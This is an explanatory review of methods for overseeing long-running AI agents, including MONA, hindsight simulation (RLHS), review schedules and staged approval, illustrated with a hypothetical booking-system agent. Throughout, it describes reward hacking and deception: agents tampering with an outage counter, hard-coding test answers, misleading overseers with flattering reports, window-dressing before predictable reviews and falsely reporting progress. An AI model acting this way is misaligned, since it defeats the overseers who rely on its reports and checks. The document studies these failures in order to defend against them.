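| She predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues, without seeing what it does next | The agent may mislead her about the step |
| A stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market or a research team, makes the prediction | The forecaster may expect a high score without warning her that it would come from a hack |
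| She finishes the task herself, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the score | The agent may steer her into completing a hack without realising it |
| The agent finishes the task in an accurate simulator | The incentives are close to those of ordinary RL, except for hacks that the simulator can't reproduce |
| The agent finishes the task in reality, and the approval repeats the calculation of ordinary RL | MONA offers no protection at all |

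They expect that it will often be right to base approval on the overseer's own prediction of how useful a step will be, assuming the agent continues. Their main experiments used this kind of approval. It lets the overseer approve a step in a plan she couldn't have completed herself, if she can see why the step helps.

A better forecaster can make approval more dangerous. Suppose traders in a prediction market notice that the agent has changed the outage counter. They correctly predict excellent reviews, and the price rises. If the overseer uses the price as her approval, she rewards the change without knowing about it. Filan describes the danger as arising at a middle level of knowledge, where the overseer foresees the good reviews but not the bad means of getting them. She would have no reason to reward the change if she didn't foresee the reviews, and she would reject it if she also understood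 where they would come from. Lindner thinks this combination is unlikely in a person's own judgement but agrees that a prediction market could produce it.

The same concern applies to the surrogate index, which estimates final results from early measurements. In *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah rule out step rewards that developers derive by working backwards from results. If the booking company kept refitting its index to the agent's own recent projects, the index would come to give high scores to any early step that had preceded good reviews, including a change to the counter.

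The overseer can still look at some of an action's effects. One reply below the post recommends showing her the immediate effect, such as the page that opens after a click, because this prevents silly mistakes and should be safe. Other researchers want overseers to see much later consequences, even if only simulated, because a judgment made without them can reward an answer that merely pleases the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues think it is safer to keep results out of the approval and find other remedies for single-step hacks.

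### A small test with a learned overseer

If an agent takes thousands of steps a month, no person can approve each one. A model would have to do most of the approving, and that model would also be imperfectly trained. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examines the effect of replacing the ideal overseer in the grid world with a learned one.

Heath, an independent researcher, first checked the original team's released data. Agents trained with ordinary RL blocked the camera and hacked in 91.5% of episodes, and behaved as the designers intended in 7.7%. Agents trained with MONA and ideal approval hacked in 0% and behaved as intended in 99.9%. These figures come from the original runs, so they confirm what the data contain but aren't an independent replication.

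Heath built the learned overseer from two simple models trained on examples of behaviour. One predicted the probability that the agent would go on to do the task as intended, and the other predicted the probability that it would hack. The approval was the difference between the two probabilities. In the best run the agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of episodes.

An agent that can hardly push a box into a hole has little chance of carrying out a more complicated trick, as Heath acknowledges, so this result doesn't show that the agent traded some ability for safety. Training lasted between 768 and 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. Longer training might produce a capable and honest agent, or one that finds the overseer's weaknesses, and we can't tell from the pilot which is more likely.

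### Hacks that fit into one step

MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take only a single step. In the programming experiment, some agents wrote programs that checked for each test's input and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. Thorough tests don't prevent this. The researchers discouraged it by penalizing long programs, since a list of special cases makes a program longer.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that replacing multi-step hacks with single-step ones is still progress. A single action gives the agent fewer ways to tamper with its evaluation, and it usually does less harm. A long series of actions can also lead to a situation so unfamiliar that the overseer no longer knows what good work looks like and is likely to trust whatever number the system reports.

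The protection this gives depends on the size of a step, which the developers choose. If the booking company counted a whole month's work as one step, the agent could change the outage counter in the first week and benefit from it in the fourth, and MONA would not prevent it. If every command were a step, the overseer would see the change to the counter as a separate step, but she or her model would have to judge thousands of commands, most of which mean little in isolation. Farquhar and colleagues advise making a step the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately. A step must also be small enough that the agent can't do unacceptable damage within it. For a very capable agent, there may be no size that meets both conditions.

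One commenter on the post asked whether the agent would learn to fool its judges with actions that look good but accomplish nothing. The reply gave the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. A careless overseer might approve a click on "Menu" when the agent should have clicked "Book". But she sees what has happened so far, so she would probably approve going back and clicking the right link. The agent would be somewhat inefficient but not useless.

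This reply is convincing when mistakes become visible within a few steps, but those in the backup repair take longer to appear. If the overseer approves a superficial repair and a thorough one equally, MONA gives the agent no reason to prefer the thorough one, and months of further approvals won't correct the error.

### What the overseer can't foresee

In 2016, the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in their second game baffled experts, who later recognised it as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have been very unlikely to produce such a move, because an overseer wouldn't have approved it in advance, and they accept this loss. The rules of Go define exactly what winning means, so a strategy that wins is a good one, however strange it looks. In most other work, a strange strategy with a high score may be a discovery or a hack, and the overseer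 may be unable to tell which.

Filan, who follows computer Go closely, doubts that this move is a good example. Lee thought about it for a long time, and commentators found it unusual but didn't dismiss it. Certain opening moves might be better examples, because they look bad until one has followed the game for about ten more moves. As a direct test, Filan suggests training a Go program with MONA, using approval from a program that plays like a strong amateur, and measuring how far the trained program surpasses its overseer.

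Farquhar and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained MONA agent will do at least as well as an expert if the approval for each step equals the total reward that the expert could expect to earn from the new position. The agent can do better than the expert because it always picks the action that the expert's evaluation ranks highest, whereas the expert sometimes picks a worse one. If the approval comes from a perfect player, the agent will be perfect too. But both results assume an overseer who can evaluate every position exactly, and nobody knows how to provide one for a year-long plan.

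The experiments offer limited evidence that an agent can learn more than its overseer tells it. Performance on the true measure rose during MONA training in both language-model tasks. In the programming task, however, the agent had instructions to perform badly and the overseer didn't, so some of the rise may have come from the agent recovering abilities the model already had.

For long-run work such as the backup repair, relying on the overseer's foresight can cause either underinvestment or overinvestment. Take the earlier example in which an investment of $x$ returns $20\sqrt{x}$. Suppose the overseer can see $x$ but believes that it will return $k\sqrt{x}$. Her approval is then $k\sqrt{x} - x$, and an agent trained on it invests

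$$x = \left(\frac{k}{2}\right)^2.$$

If she correctly thinks $k = 20$, the agent invests 100 and the net value is 100. If she thinks $k = 10$, it invests 25, and if she thinks $k = 30$, it invests 225. Either mistake reduces the true net value to 75. Training only on approval sets the review weight to 1, so if she can't see $x$ at all, the agent invests nothing, as in the earlier example with a hidden amount.

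The overseer will usually know less about the project than the agent does. The agent may have read every log and concluded that it should pause a nightly job for one day to trace an intermittent fault. To approve this proposal for the right reason, the overseer must distinguish it from the many others that sound just as sensible but would reveal nothing, and she might have to repeat much of the agent's investigation to do that. Agents often need to gather information this way, and the value of doing so is hard to show in advance.

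Lindner is more optimistic, because he can recognise a good research proposal that he wouldn't have thought of himself. His optimism depends on how well reviewers can recognise good plans in advance, and the experts who rated research ideas before anyone had tested them judged them poorly.

Even so, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking, and that better monitoring should come first. They recommended considering MONA when even a few disguised failures would be intolerable and the monitor can't be trusted to catch them all. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, by agents taking a security test, makes long hacks a more pressing concern than they were in early 2025. We don't know whether MONA would have prevented the attack, because none of the experiments described here tested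 it on anything similar. The core team had by then moved on to other work, and invited others to try MONA on tasks that weren't chosen for being easy to hack.

### Does short-sighted training produce a short-sighted agent?

In a 2020 essay against myopic training, Richard Ngo questioned whether rewarding one step at a time does much to prevent long-term scheming. An agent can learn which steps an overseer will approve only by predicting what the overseer expects them to lead to, so it must learn a good deal about long-term consequences. An agent that cared about those consequences for their own sake might choose nearly the same steps in training as one that cared only about the next approval, so training would do little to favour the short-sighted one.

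The two could behave very differently in an unfamiliar situation. Suppose the agent running the booking system has learned to pursue high usage of the software because its overseer generally approved of steps that increased usage. If it later finds a way to stop the clinics from switching to a competitor, it might accept the overseer's disapproval now to secure years of high usage. If it did, training would penalise that choice, but only after the damage was done.

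Farquhar and colleagues accept that this could happen. RL with MONA gives the agent no incentive to give up approval now for a later advantage, but the agent's goals needn't match its reward. It might choose an action now that commits its future selves to those goals. They consider this a reasonable concern but not an inevitable outcome.

Ngo also argued that an agent can exploit mistakes in how an overseer imagines the future. Filan retells his example of an AI that writes a book one paragraph at a time. The overseer reads the opening paragraph, imagines a book that sells well, and approves the paragraph without realising that the book will be propaganda for AI. Her approval rewards the agent for the first step of a plan that she would have rejected if she had understood it.

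Lindner agrees that an agent following such a plan could score well under MONA, but he doubts that training would produce such an agent. Training starts from ordinary behaviour and changes it gradually, and the early steps of a hack usually look strange or useless to the overseer. Filan replies with a deliberately far-fetched case in which each small change makes the overseer slightly less critical, so the agent gets slightly more approval. Lindner accepts the logic but questions how likely the case is.

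Experiments could narrow this disagreement. Researchers could train an agent with MONA, then put it in a new setting where one action gets less approval now but leads to much higher scores later. An agent that has learned only to seek the next approval should avoid that action. If the agent takes it, the training hasn't made its aims short-sighted. Avoiding it would be weaker evidence that the training worked, since an agent with long-term aims might do the same if it missed the opportunity or realised it was being tested.

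## Does it help to show the reviewer results, real or simulated, before asking for a verdict?

Approval rewards depend on what the overseer expects, and an agent can raise her expectations by describing its work well. She would be harder to mislead if she saw the results before giving her verdict. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, proposes showing evaluators simulated results to avoid waiting for real ones. In the paper's experiments, this made small models much more honest as shopping assistants. Running the booking system for a year is a harder case, because the agent acts many times and the simulation has to cover months.

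### Foresight value and hindsight value

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and asks an AI assistant about a set whose listing doesn't give the resolution. After the advice, the shopper has some state of mind $z$, which includes a belief $b(s \mid z)$ about each possible state of the world $s$. Let $EU(s,z)$ be how well things will turn out on average if $s$ is true and the shopper acts on $z$. The foresight value of the advice is what the shopper expects from it:

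$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \sum_s b(s \mid z)\,EU(s,z).$$

The hindsight value replaces the shopper's beliefs with a simulator's probabilities $P(s)$:

$$V_{\text{hindsight}} = \sum_s P(s)\,EU(s,z).$$

The state of mind $z$ still appears in the second formula because the advice affects what the shopper buys. It no longer affects the estimate of how good the television is.

As an invented example, suppose a set with 8K is worth 1 to the shopper, a set without it is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. The chance that this set has 8K is 20%. If the assistant admits that it doesn't know, the shopper buys nothing, and the foresight and hindsight values are both 0. If it falsely claims that the set has 8K, the shopper becomes 90% confident and buys. The foresight value is then $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, and the hindsight value is $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$. Training on immediate ratings therefore rewards the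 false claim, and the reward increases with how convincing the claim is.

Asking evaluators to think ahead doesn't remove this incentive. *When AI Gives Advice*, a 2025 comparison of human and AI advice, asked raters to imagine someone following the advice for several months. That may produce more careful ratings, but the advice still shapes what the raters imagine.

### Advice, decision, outcome, rating

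Each training example in RLHS begins with a conversation between the assistant and a simulated customer, who then decides which product to buy, if any. Next, a simulator works out what the customer discovers, for instance that the television doesn't have 8K after all. After this step, an evaluator compares the assistant's service with another assistant's, and training uses the comparison as in RLHF. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, acted as customer, simulator and evaluator in the main experiments. An earlier version of *RLHS* considered delaying people's feedback so that they could judge real results.

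The simulator must not see the assistant's advice. If the false claim raised its estimate as much as the shopper's, it would also put the chance of 8K at 90%, and the hindsight value would return to 0.8. A simulator that sees only the product data may still be wrong, but the assistant can't increase its error by exaggerating.

Liang and colleagues correctly conclude that even an inaccurate simulator gives the assistant no incentive to distort its predictions, but such a simulator can still reward bad advice. If it puts the chance of 8K at 60% when the true chance is 20%, buying appears to be worth 0.2. That is more than buying nothing, so the false claim again earns the higher reward.

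The method also depends on how much the evaluator learns. With partial hindsight, customers find out only about the product they bought, while with full hindsight, which Liang and colleagues call "oracle" hindsight, they also learn about the alternatives. In one of their examples, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two of the three on offer had them, at $950 and $770. An assistant trained with partial hindsight claimed that only the $950 machine did. The customer bought it and found that it had adjustable racks, but didn't learn that the $770 machine had them too.

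### Training shopping assistants

In the main experiments, the assistant could see the features of three products in a simulated shop, but the customer couldn't. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 comparisons for training and tested the assistants on 1,200 more cases. They scored true value as 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked the required feature. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. The $950 dishwasher would score $770/950 \approx 0.81$.

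After training on immediate feedback, a small model, Llama-2-7B, had an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the true value of its service was −0.71. After training with partial hindsight, its rating was 0.41 and the true value was 0.18. Customers who never bought anything would have scored 0, so the second assistant was only slightly better than no assistant, and the first was much worse.

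These figures come from a training method in which the model keeps producing new answers and receiving rewards for them. When the model learned from a fixed set of comparisons instead, immediate feedback did less harm, with a true value of −0.51. This is likely because a model that keeps trying new answers has more chances to find ones that mislead the evaluator.

Liang and colleagues also replaced the large simulator with the small assistant's underlying model. Its predictions were less accurate, but the true value was still 0.12. This supports their claim that a simulator can be useful without being very good, at least when it only has to predict whether a product meets a stated requirement. The method also raised true value in simulated restaurant recommendations and course advising.

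Some of the honesty carried over to other tasks. Another small model, Llama-3-8B, answered 57% of the question-answering items correctly on HaluEval, which tests whether models can recognise invented information. Its score fell to 50% after training on immediate feedback in the shop but was 58% after training with hindsight, so on that test hindsight mostly avoided the harm done by ordinary RLHF. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) describes the harm more broadly, arguing that reward hacking makes language models indifferent to truth, so they also produce vague wording and empty rhetoric.

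### Two hundred people judge the assistants

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people, one trained on immediate feedback and one with partial hindsight. Each participant received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, asked the assistant about features or prices, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

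| Measure | Immediate feedback (RLHF) | Partial hindsight (RLHS) |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings would have given an overseer no reason to prefer either assistant. They correlated significantly with true value for the assistant trained with hindsight, but not for the one trained on immediate feedback. So training on a rating can make it useless as a measurement, and an overseer who tested her rating method on an older, honest model might not notice.

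The study covered only ten shopping situations, with prepared answers to participants' questions, so it provides less independent evidence than 200 participants would suggest. Participants also didn't spend their own money. Still, the differences are large, and Liang and colleagues report that the hindsight assistant did consistently better across the ten situations.

### Can a model stand in for the person judging?

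All the training feedback came from a language model, so the results also depend on how well it imitates people. Liang and colleagues checked this on ten scenarios, each judged by 30 people. The model preferred the same store as the majority in all ten, and its purchasing decisions matched people's 95% of the time.

Predicting a majority is easier than predicting one person. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a language model used some of a buyer's choices between pairs of product descriptions to predict the rest. It was right 61.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers considered this accuracy too low to replace human evaluation.

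Evidence from software work is also mixed. *TellOnce* (2026) compares simulated users of coding agents with five AI researchers. When a researcher had corrected the agent, the simulated feedback identified the preference behind the correction about two thirds of the time. The head of engineering at the booking company has her own views on how much risk to accept, so a simulated version of her might agree with most engineers and still misjudge what she would approve.

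### From one purchase to a year of work

Liang and colleagues say that a simple query to a simulator may not capture cause and effect in long, multi-stage processes. The booking system adds at least one more difficulty because its agent does more than give advice.

A simulator doesn't need a shopping assistant's words as input, because they don't change the television, but it can't predict anything about the booking system without the agent's changes to the software. The company can hide the agent's report from the simulator, which removes the reward for a flattering description. But the agent still chooses the code, so training will favour whatever the simulator overrates, such as a superficial repair that it rates as thorough.

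Chance also affects the verdict more when the overseer sees results. Suppose a backup repair costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100 that would otherwise happen in one year out of five. Its average net value is $0.2 \times 100 - 10 = 10$, so it is worth making. But in four simulated years out of five, the database doesn't fail and the repair looks like a waste. If the overseer sees one year at a time and prefers whichever version did better, a reward model will learn from her choices that skipping the repair is better.

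A simulator has an advantage over waiting for real results because it can run the same year with and without the repair. The real year happens only once, so nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. With a simulator, the overseer can average the difference over many pairs of runs. In this example the difference has a standard deviation of 40, so it takes 64 pairs for the average gain of 10 to equal two standard errors. People may also misread real results that arrive late. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) reports such a bias in people who played a game with several AI advisers.

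How far ahead must the overseer see? Liang and colleagues give a worst-case answer for a process that never ends. If she sees $N$ periods ahead and later rewards shrink by a factor $d$ each period, her estimate of the difference between two agents can be wrong by at most

$$\frac{d^{N+1}}{1-d}\,(r_{\max}-r_{\min}),$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest rewards possible in one period. That is a share $d^{N+1}$ of the largest difference there could be. With a monthly factor of 0.9, seeing twelve months ahead leaves 25% undecided. With 0.992, which corresponds to discounting at about 10% a year, it leaves 90%. Most real differences would be far below this bound, but the result gives little assurance to a company that expects to run its system for many years. It also assumes that the results she sees are correct.

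### How errors grow in longer simulations

A simulator that predicts one step at a time has to use its own earlier predictions as the starting point for later ones. Suppose each month adds a new error of 1% and multiplies the existing error by $g$. After twelve months, the total error is

$$1\% \times \left(1 + g + g^2 + \dots + g^{11}\right).$$

This is about 5% if $g = 0.8$, 12% if $g = 1$ and 40% if $g = 1.2$. Accuracy over one month is therefore a poor guide to accuracy over a year unless we also know whether errors fade or grow. In *SmallWorlds* (2025), a test of simulators in simple physical settings, one model's error started low but grew exponentially, while the errors of three others grew less. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists several remedies, such as regularly correcting the simulation against real observations, and concludes that none eliminates the problem.

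Language models can simulate some long sequences well. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to simulate text-based environments. Agents worked out their actions inside the simulation, and the researchers then replayed those actions in the real environment. In three environments with fixed rules, the replays succeeded on average 91% to 96% as often as agents that acted in the real environment from the start. In an open-ended web shop, they succeeded only 67% as often.

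Ranking the two environments by one-step accuracy would have been misleading. The simulator predicted the next state exactly 79% of the time in the web shop and 71% in TextWorld, a text game, yet the ratio for TextWorld was 0.92. Many of the simulator's errors in TextWorld may have been harmless differences in wording.

The booking system resembles the web shop more than the games, and clinics, suppliers and attackers also make decisions that affect it. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models predict when other people are acting too. One test used records of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write their orders in secret. The best model predicted the whole next board correctly 65.1% of the time when given everyone's orders, but only 20.8% of the time when given one player's. When each army and fleet was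 scored separately, a more lenient measure, the model scored 84.3% with one player's orders, hardly better than the 81.5% for assuming that nothing would move.

Longer histories and larger models helped little. The models also overestimated how often plans would succeed, so an overseer who relied on their estimates would be too willing to approve ambitious plans.

Better information can help in more predictable settings. *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gave written tutorials to models that simulate computer use. Agents performed up to 23.4% better than with the comparison methods, and the benefit was greatest in longer simulations. The booking company might similarly provide manuals and past incident reports, which could show how a database recovers from a failure, but not which clinics will join in June.

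### Foresight or hindsight?

Farquhar and colleagues, who developed MONA, see RLHS as a remedy for sycophancy, a single-step hack in which a model tells people what they want to hear. They are concerned with multi-step reward hacking, which returned in their loan experiment when approval depended on playing out the rest of the task. For future systems with superhuman abilities, they consider it safer to use foresight feedback and deal with single-step hacks by other means.

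The two sets of experiments don't contradict each other. In the simulated shop, the assistant could mislead a customer about a purchase but had no later step in which to benefit from an earlier one. The loan agent did have one. The booking system allows both kinds of hack:

| What the agent does | Foresight approval with MONA | Verdict after simulated results |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a superficial repair and describes it as thorough | Earns reward if the overseer believes the description | Loses reward if the simulation shows the database failing |
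| Changes the outage counter in February to look better from March | Gains nothing in February from the later reviews | Earns reward if the overseer sees only the simulated counter |
| Makes a useful repair whose value the overseer can't foresee | Earns too little reward | Earns reward if the simulator predicts the benefit |
| Writes code that the simulator overrates | Gains nothing from the simulator's mistake | Earns reward |

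Whether the overseer catches the altered counter depends on what the simulation displays. A good simulator could show her how many patients failed to book an appointment, whatever the counter recorded. But someone has to decide to display that number, and the overseer can't ask for evidence of tricks she hasn't thought of.

Neither team tested a combination of the two methods. One could train the overseer, instead of the agent, on simulated results. Before the agent's training begins, she could study what happened after many past repairs and learn to recognise superficial ones. This fits MONA's rule because her approval would still be a prediction and would not depend on the results of the agent's own actions. The training would help her least with new kinds of repair.

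Another option is to keep MONA's single-step training and simulate what follows each step under a simple, fixed maintenance script. The script would only restart servers and run backups, so unlike the model that finished the loan task, it wouldn't respond to hints from the agent. But an altered counter could still make the results look better, so the overseer would need to see the simulated outages themselves.

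The company could also leave simulated results out of training and use them as a check. For a random sample of steps, the overseer would rate the step, see a simulation of its results, and rate it again. A fall like the one from 3.74 to 2.65 would suggest that the agent's descriptions were misleading her. This check works only while the agent's training doesn't depend on it. If developers keep adjusting the training until the fall disappears, the agent may have learned to satisfy both the overseer and the simulator.

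## How often should a running plan be reviewed, and what should be checked?

The overseer of a running plan has to decide when to review it. More frequent reviews take more resources but give faults less time to do damage. A short calculation can balance the two, but it needs adjusting if some faults are invisible at first or if the agent can predict when the reviews will come.

### The cost of looking and the cost of waiting

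Suppose a review costs $c$, faults arise at a rate of $r$ per day, and each fault does damage $d$ per day until a review finds it. An overseer who reviews every $T$ days spends $c/T$ a day on reviews. A fault is equally likely to arise at any time between two reviews, so it lasts $T/2$ days on average. The total cost per day is

$$\frac{c}{T} + \frac{rdT}{2},$$

which is lowest when the two terms are equal, at

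$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{rd}}.$$

In an invented example for the booking system, a review costs 200 dollars, a fault arises about once in 100 days ($r = 0.01$), and each fault does 400 dollars of damage a day. The best interval between reviews is then 10 days. At that interval, reviews cost 20 dollars a day and faults another 20, for a total of 40.

The formula assumes that faults are rare. If a second fault does no extra damage while the first is still active, the formula counts some damage twice. But with roughly a 10% chance of a fault in each interval, it overstates the damage by only about 3%.

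The exact review interval matters little. Reviewing every 5 or 20 days costs 50 a day instead of 40, and reviewing monthly costs about 67.

A broken backup procedure is a harder case because nobody notices it at first. If faults stay invisible for 60 days, each lasts 60 days longer, which adds $0.01 \times 400 \times 60 = 240$ a day. The best review interval is still 10 days, but the total is now 280, and reviewing more often won't remove the extra 240.

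Suppose a better check, restoring the database on a spare machine, reveals a broken backup immediately but raises the cost of a review from 200 to 1,200. The best interval between reviews becomes about 24 days, and the total cost falls to 98 a day. The overseer does much better with fewer reviews that include this test than with frequent reviews without it.

Faults may also become more likely as a system ages, in which case reviews should become more frequent. *Random inspection schedules with non-decreasing intensity* (1992) analyses schedules of random checks whose rate never falls.

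### Fixed dates or surprise checks

The calculation treats faults as accidents unrelated to the review schedule. But an agent that knows the date of the next review could neglect upkeep for three weeks and tidy up in the fourth. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) call this "window dressing" in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* and work out when surprise inspections are worth using.

In their model, a firm's product has either high or low quality. Effort makes high quality more likely, but it costs the firm something. The firm earns more when people believe the quality is high, and only an inspection reveals what it really is. Effort today therefore pays only if the quality it produces lasts until the next inspection. The firm keeps up full effort if, at every moment,

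$$E\left[e^{-\delta\tau}\right] \ge q,$$

where $\tau$ is the time until the next inspection and $q$ is higher when effort costs more. The rate $\delta$ measures how quickly today's effort loses its value to the firm, both because the firm discounts the future and because quality changes by chance.

With fixed dates, the firm is most tempted to slack just after an inspection, when the next one is furthest away. As the next date approaches, its incentive not to slack becomes stronger than necessary, which wastes some of the inspector's spending. If an inspection is equally likely every day, the incentive stays constant. With $\delta = 0.02$ per day and $q = 0.5$, fixed inspections can be at most $\ln 2/0.02 \approx 35$ days apart, while random inspections are needed only once every 50 days on average.

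Random inspections are therefore the cheapest way to maintain effort. Fixed dates are better when the inspector mainly wants information, because random dates sometimes fall close together and she learns little from a second inspection soon after the first. When both aims matter, the best policy may be to leave the firm alone for a set period, then inspect it with some probability, and after that inspect at random times.

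Real inspectors use both fixed and random schedules. American aviation rules require certain aircraft checks every 400 to 600 flight hours, while restaurants get surprise hygiene inspections. Varas and colleagues also cite a field experiment in which firms that received random safety inspections had 9.4% fewer injuries than uninspected firms. The experiment is evidence that inspections work, but it didn't compare random dates with fixed ones.

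Some of the model's assumptions suit AI agents well. For example, the inspector has to keep to her policy, and a company can ensure this by having a program draw the review dates. Other assumptions are doubtful. The model assumes that an inspection reveals quality perfectly, but a review in February may not show whether the backup repair was worth making. It also assumes that the firm wants a good reputation and knows the timetable, but an agent may not know that a review is due, or its training may have given it no reason to act differently if it does.

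During training, an agent may learn to tidy up just before reviews if it can predict their dates and is rewarded as much for this as for steady upkeep. Developers can remove this incentive by making the review dates unpredictable.

A complete log also reduces the need for surprise checks. A restaurant inspector sees the kitchen only on the day of the visit, but the head of engineering can read what the agent did on any day since the last review. Surprise checks are still useful for anything the log leaves out or the agent can alter.

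Fixed review dates may be better when the overseer wants the agent to admit its own failures. In *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021), the inspector does best by inspecting periodically and suspending inspections while the agent reports that it isn't complying. An inspection then could only confirm what the agent has admitted.

### Asking the agent how far it has got

A long project often has an early stage that only the agent can judge. *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress* (Green and Taylor, 2016) studies a project that needs two breakthroughs. Everyone can see the second, because it completes the project, but only the agent knows whether it has made the first. The agent can secretly divert the project's funding to its own use instead of working. The paper cites a 2006 survey in which 86% of software practitioners had come across false reports, most often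 about estimates and progress.

A single final deadline works badly. Suppose a project needs two breakthroughs, each taking 30 days of work on average. Ten days before the deadline, an agent that has made the first breakthrough has a 28% chance of finishing, compared with 4.5% for an agent that hasn't. With five days left, the chances are 15% and 1.2%. At some point an agent without the first breakthrough will stop trying and divert the remaining money. The overseer could set an earlier date for ending the project if the agent has reported no progress, but then the agent would falsely claim progress just before that date.

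Green and Taylor found that the best contract has a soft deadline. At the deadline, the overseer asks whether the agent has made the first breakthrough. If the agent says yes, she gives it a short, fixed time to finish. If it says no, she puts the project on probation and cancels it with the same probability each day. If the agent makes the breakthrough during probation, it reports this and gets the same fixed time to finish.

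An agent that reports a breakthrough gets $L$ more days, while one that reports none goes on probation with a daily cancellation risk of $1/L$, which also lasts $L$ days on average if it makes no progress. An agent without a breakthrough can therefore divert the same amount of money on average either way, and gains nothing by lying. An agent that has made the breakthrough prefers to report it, since staying silent risks cancellation. For a project worth far more than it costs to run, $L$ is about 1.15 times the average length of a stage, by the paper's formula. With 30-day stages, the agent gets 34 more days if it reports a breakthrough, or a cancellation risk of about 3% a day if it doesn't.

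Surprisingly, the reports are useful even though nobody can check them. But the overseer must be willing to cancel a project that she knows is still worth finishing. Feng, Westerfield and colleagues study projects that suffer late setbacks, where the best policy also chooses at random between cancelling and extending. They find that a sponsor who can't commit to the random choice gives the contractor more time. A company could let a program make the random choice, as long as nobody overrides it.

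The contract also relies on the agent wanting money and continued funding. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that this part of the economic theory doesn't apply to AI. They think an AI agent doesn't pursue interests of its own but may have dispositions that differ from what its overseer wants. If so, a contract that makes lying unprofitable may not stop an agent from reporting falsely out of habit. The agents that claimed to have read every file seem to have had this habit.

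Many software projects have a simpler solution. Green and Taylor point out that an overseer who could see the first breakthrough could end the project if it hadn't happened by a certain date. For example, a successful restore test would let the head of engineering see that the backup works without having to ask.

### Committing in stages, with reversible steps first

An overseer can approve a year-long plan in stages. *Informative Milestones in Experimentation* describes how venture capitalists fund risky companies this way. An early stage, such as building a prototype, gives them information about the project at low cost, and they can stop funding it if the results are bad.

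Suppose a plan costs 100 and has a 30% chance of working, in which case it returns 250. Approving all of it loses 25 on average, since $0.3 \times 250 - 100 = -25$. Now suppose the first 20 of spending reveals whether the plan works, and the company spends the other 80 only if it does. The average result is

$$-20 + 0.3 \times (250 - 80) = 31.$$

The company gains by trying a plan that it should have rejected if it had to commit to the whole plan at once. If half of the bad plans also pass the first stage, the gain falls to 3. The gain therefore depends on how well the milestone predicts the final result, and an agent that has learned to pass milestones can eliminate that gain.

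Stages can also limit what the agent can do. Zhu and Cai recommend widening an agent's authority only as far as there is evidence that people can detect its failures and recover from them safely. They distinguish between making recommendations, taking reversible actions with approval, and changing things directly. They present this as a guideline, not an experimental finding. In the booking system, the agent might propose backup repairs in January, carry them out in February while the old procedure is still running, and change the live system on its own only after several successful restore tests.

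Keeping the old procedure running makes a fault less harmful, though it doesn't make the fault visible any sooner. Suppose it cuts the damage from 400 a day to 40. Damage during the 60 days when a fault is invisible then adds 24 a day to the total cost instead of 240. The best review interval lengthens to about 32 days, so monthly reviews are about right, and the total cost falls from 280 a day to about 37.

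A step may be reversible only for a while. The company can restore last week's database, but it would lose every appointment patients have booked since. An overseer who relies on being able to reverse a change needs to know how long that will be possible and schedule a review before that time runs out. Some actions, such as sending patient records to an outside service, can't be reversed at all and need approval beforehand.

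*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) proposes a way to adjust an agent's caution automatically. Several overseers, which may be weaker models, score each possible action and a safe default, such as doing nothing. The more an action's scores differ from the default's, the larger its penalty. After each action, the method increases the penalty's weight if the action caused harm and reduces it slightly otherwise. In tests on coding tasks and text games, the rate of harmful actions stayed close to the chosen target.

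The method depends on detecting harm promptly. If faults in the booking system stay hidden for 60 days, those two months will count as evidence of safety, and the agent will get more freedom while the faults accumulate.

### Holding back the reward

A company can also wait for the results before it settles the agent's reward. *Informative Milestones in Experimentation* notes that in other economic models of staged projects with a single agent, all payment comes at the end. In Green and Taylor's contract, the agent earns money only if the project succeeds, and earns less if success comes later.

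For an AI agent in training, developers could give an early reward and revise it. Let $A$ be the overseer's assessment now and $V$ the true value that she learns later. The agent receives $A$ at first and a correction of $V - A$ when the results arrive. If the correction always comes, the total is $V$ and the review weight is zero. If it comes for only one attempt in ten, the average total is

$$A + 0.1(V - A) = 0.9A + 0.1V,$$

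so the review weight is still 0.9. Multiplying the corrections by ten would bring the average back to $V$, as long as the agent can't influence which attempts get one. But rewards would then vary a great deal from one attempt to the next, which slows learning.

Using late results also brings back the problem MONA was meant to prevent, because the agent could raise a reward settled in December by altering the outage counter in February. The developers would need a measure the agent can't alter, such as the clinics' own records of failed bookings.

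By the time the results arrive, the company may have replaced the model. A late reward can't improve a model that nobody is training any more. Developers could use the old agent's logged actions and corrected rewards to train its successor, but that works less well if the successor would have acted differently. They could also correct the reward model, or the rules the overseer uses to judge repairs. Those corrections would still be useful after the company had replaced the agent several times.

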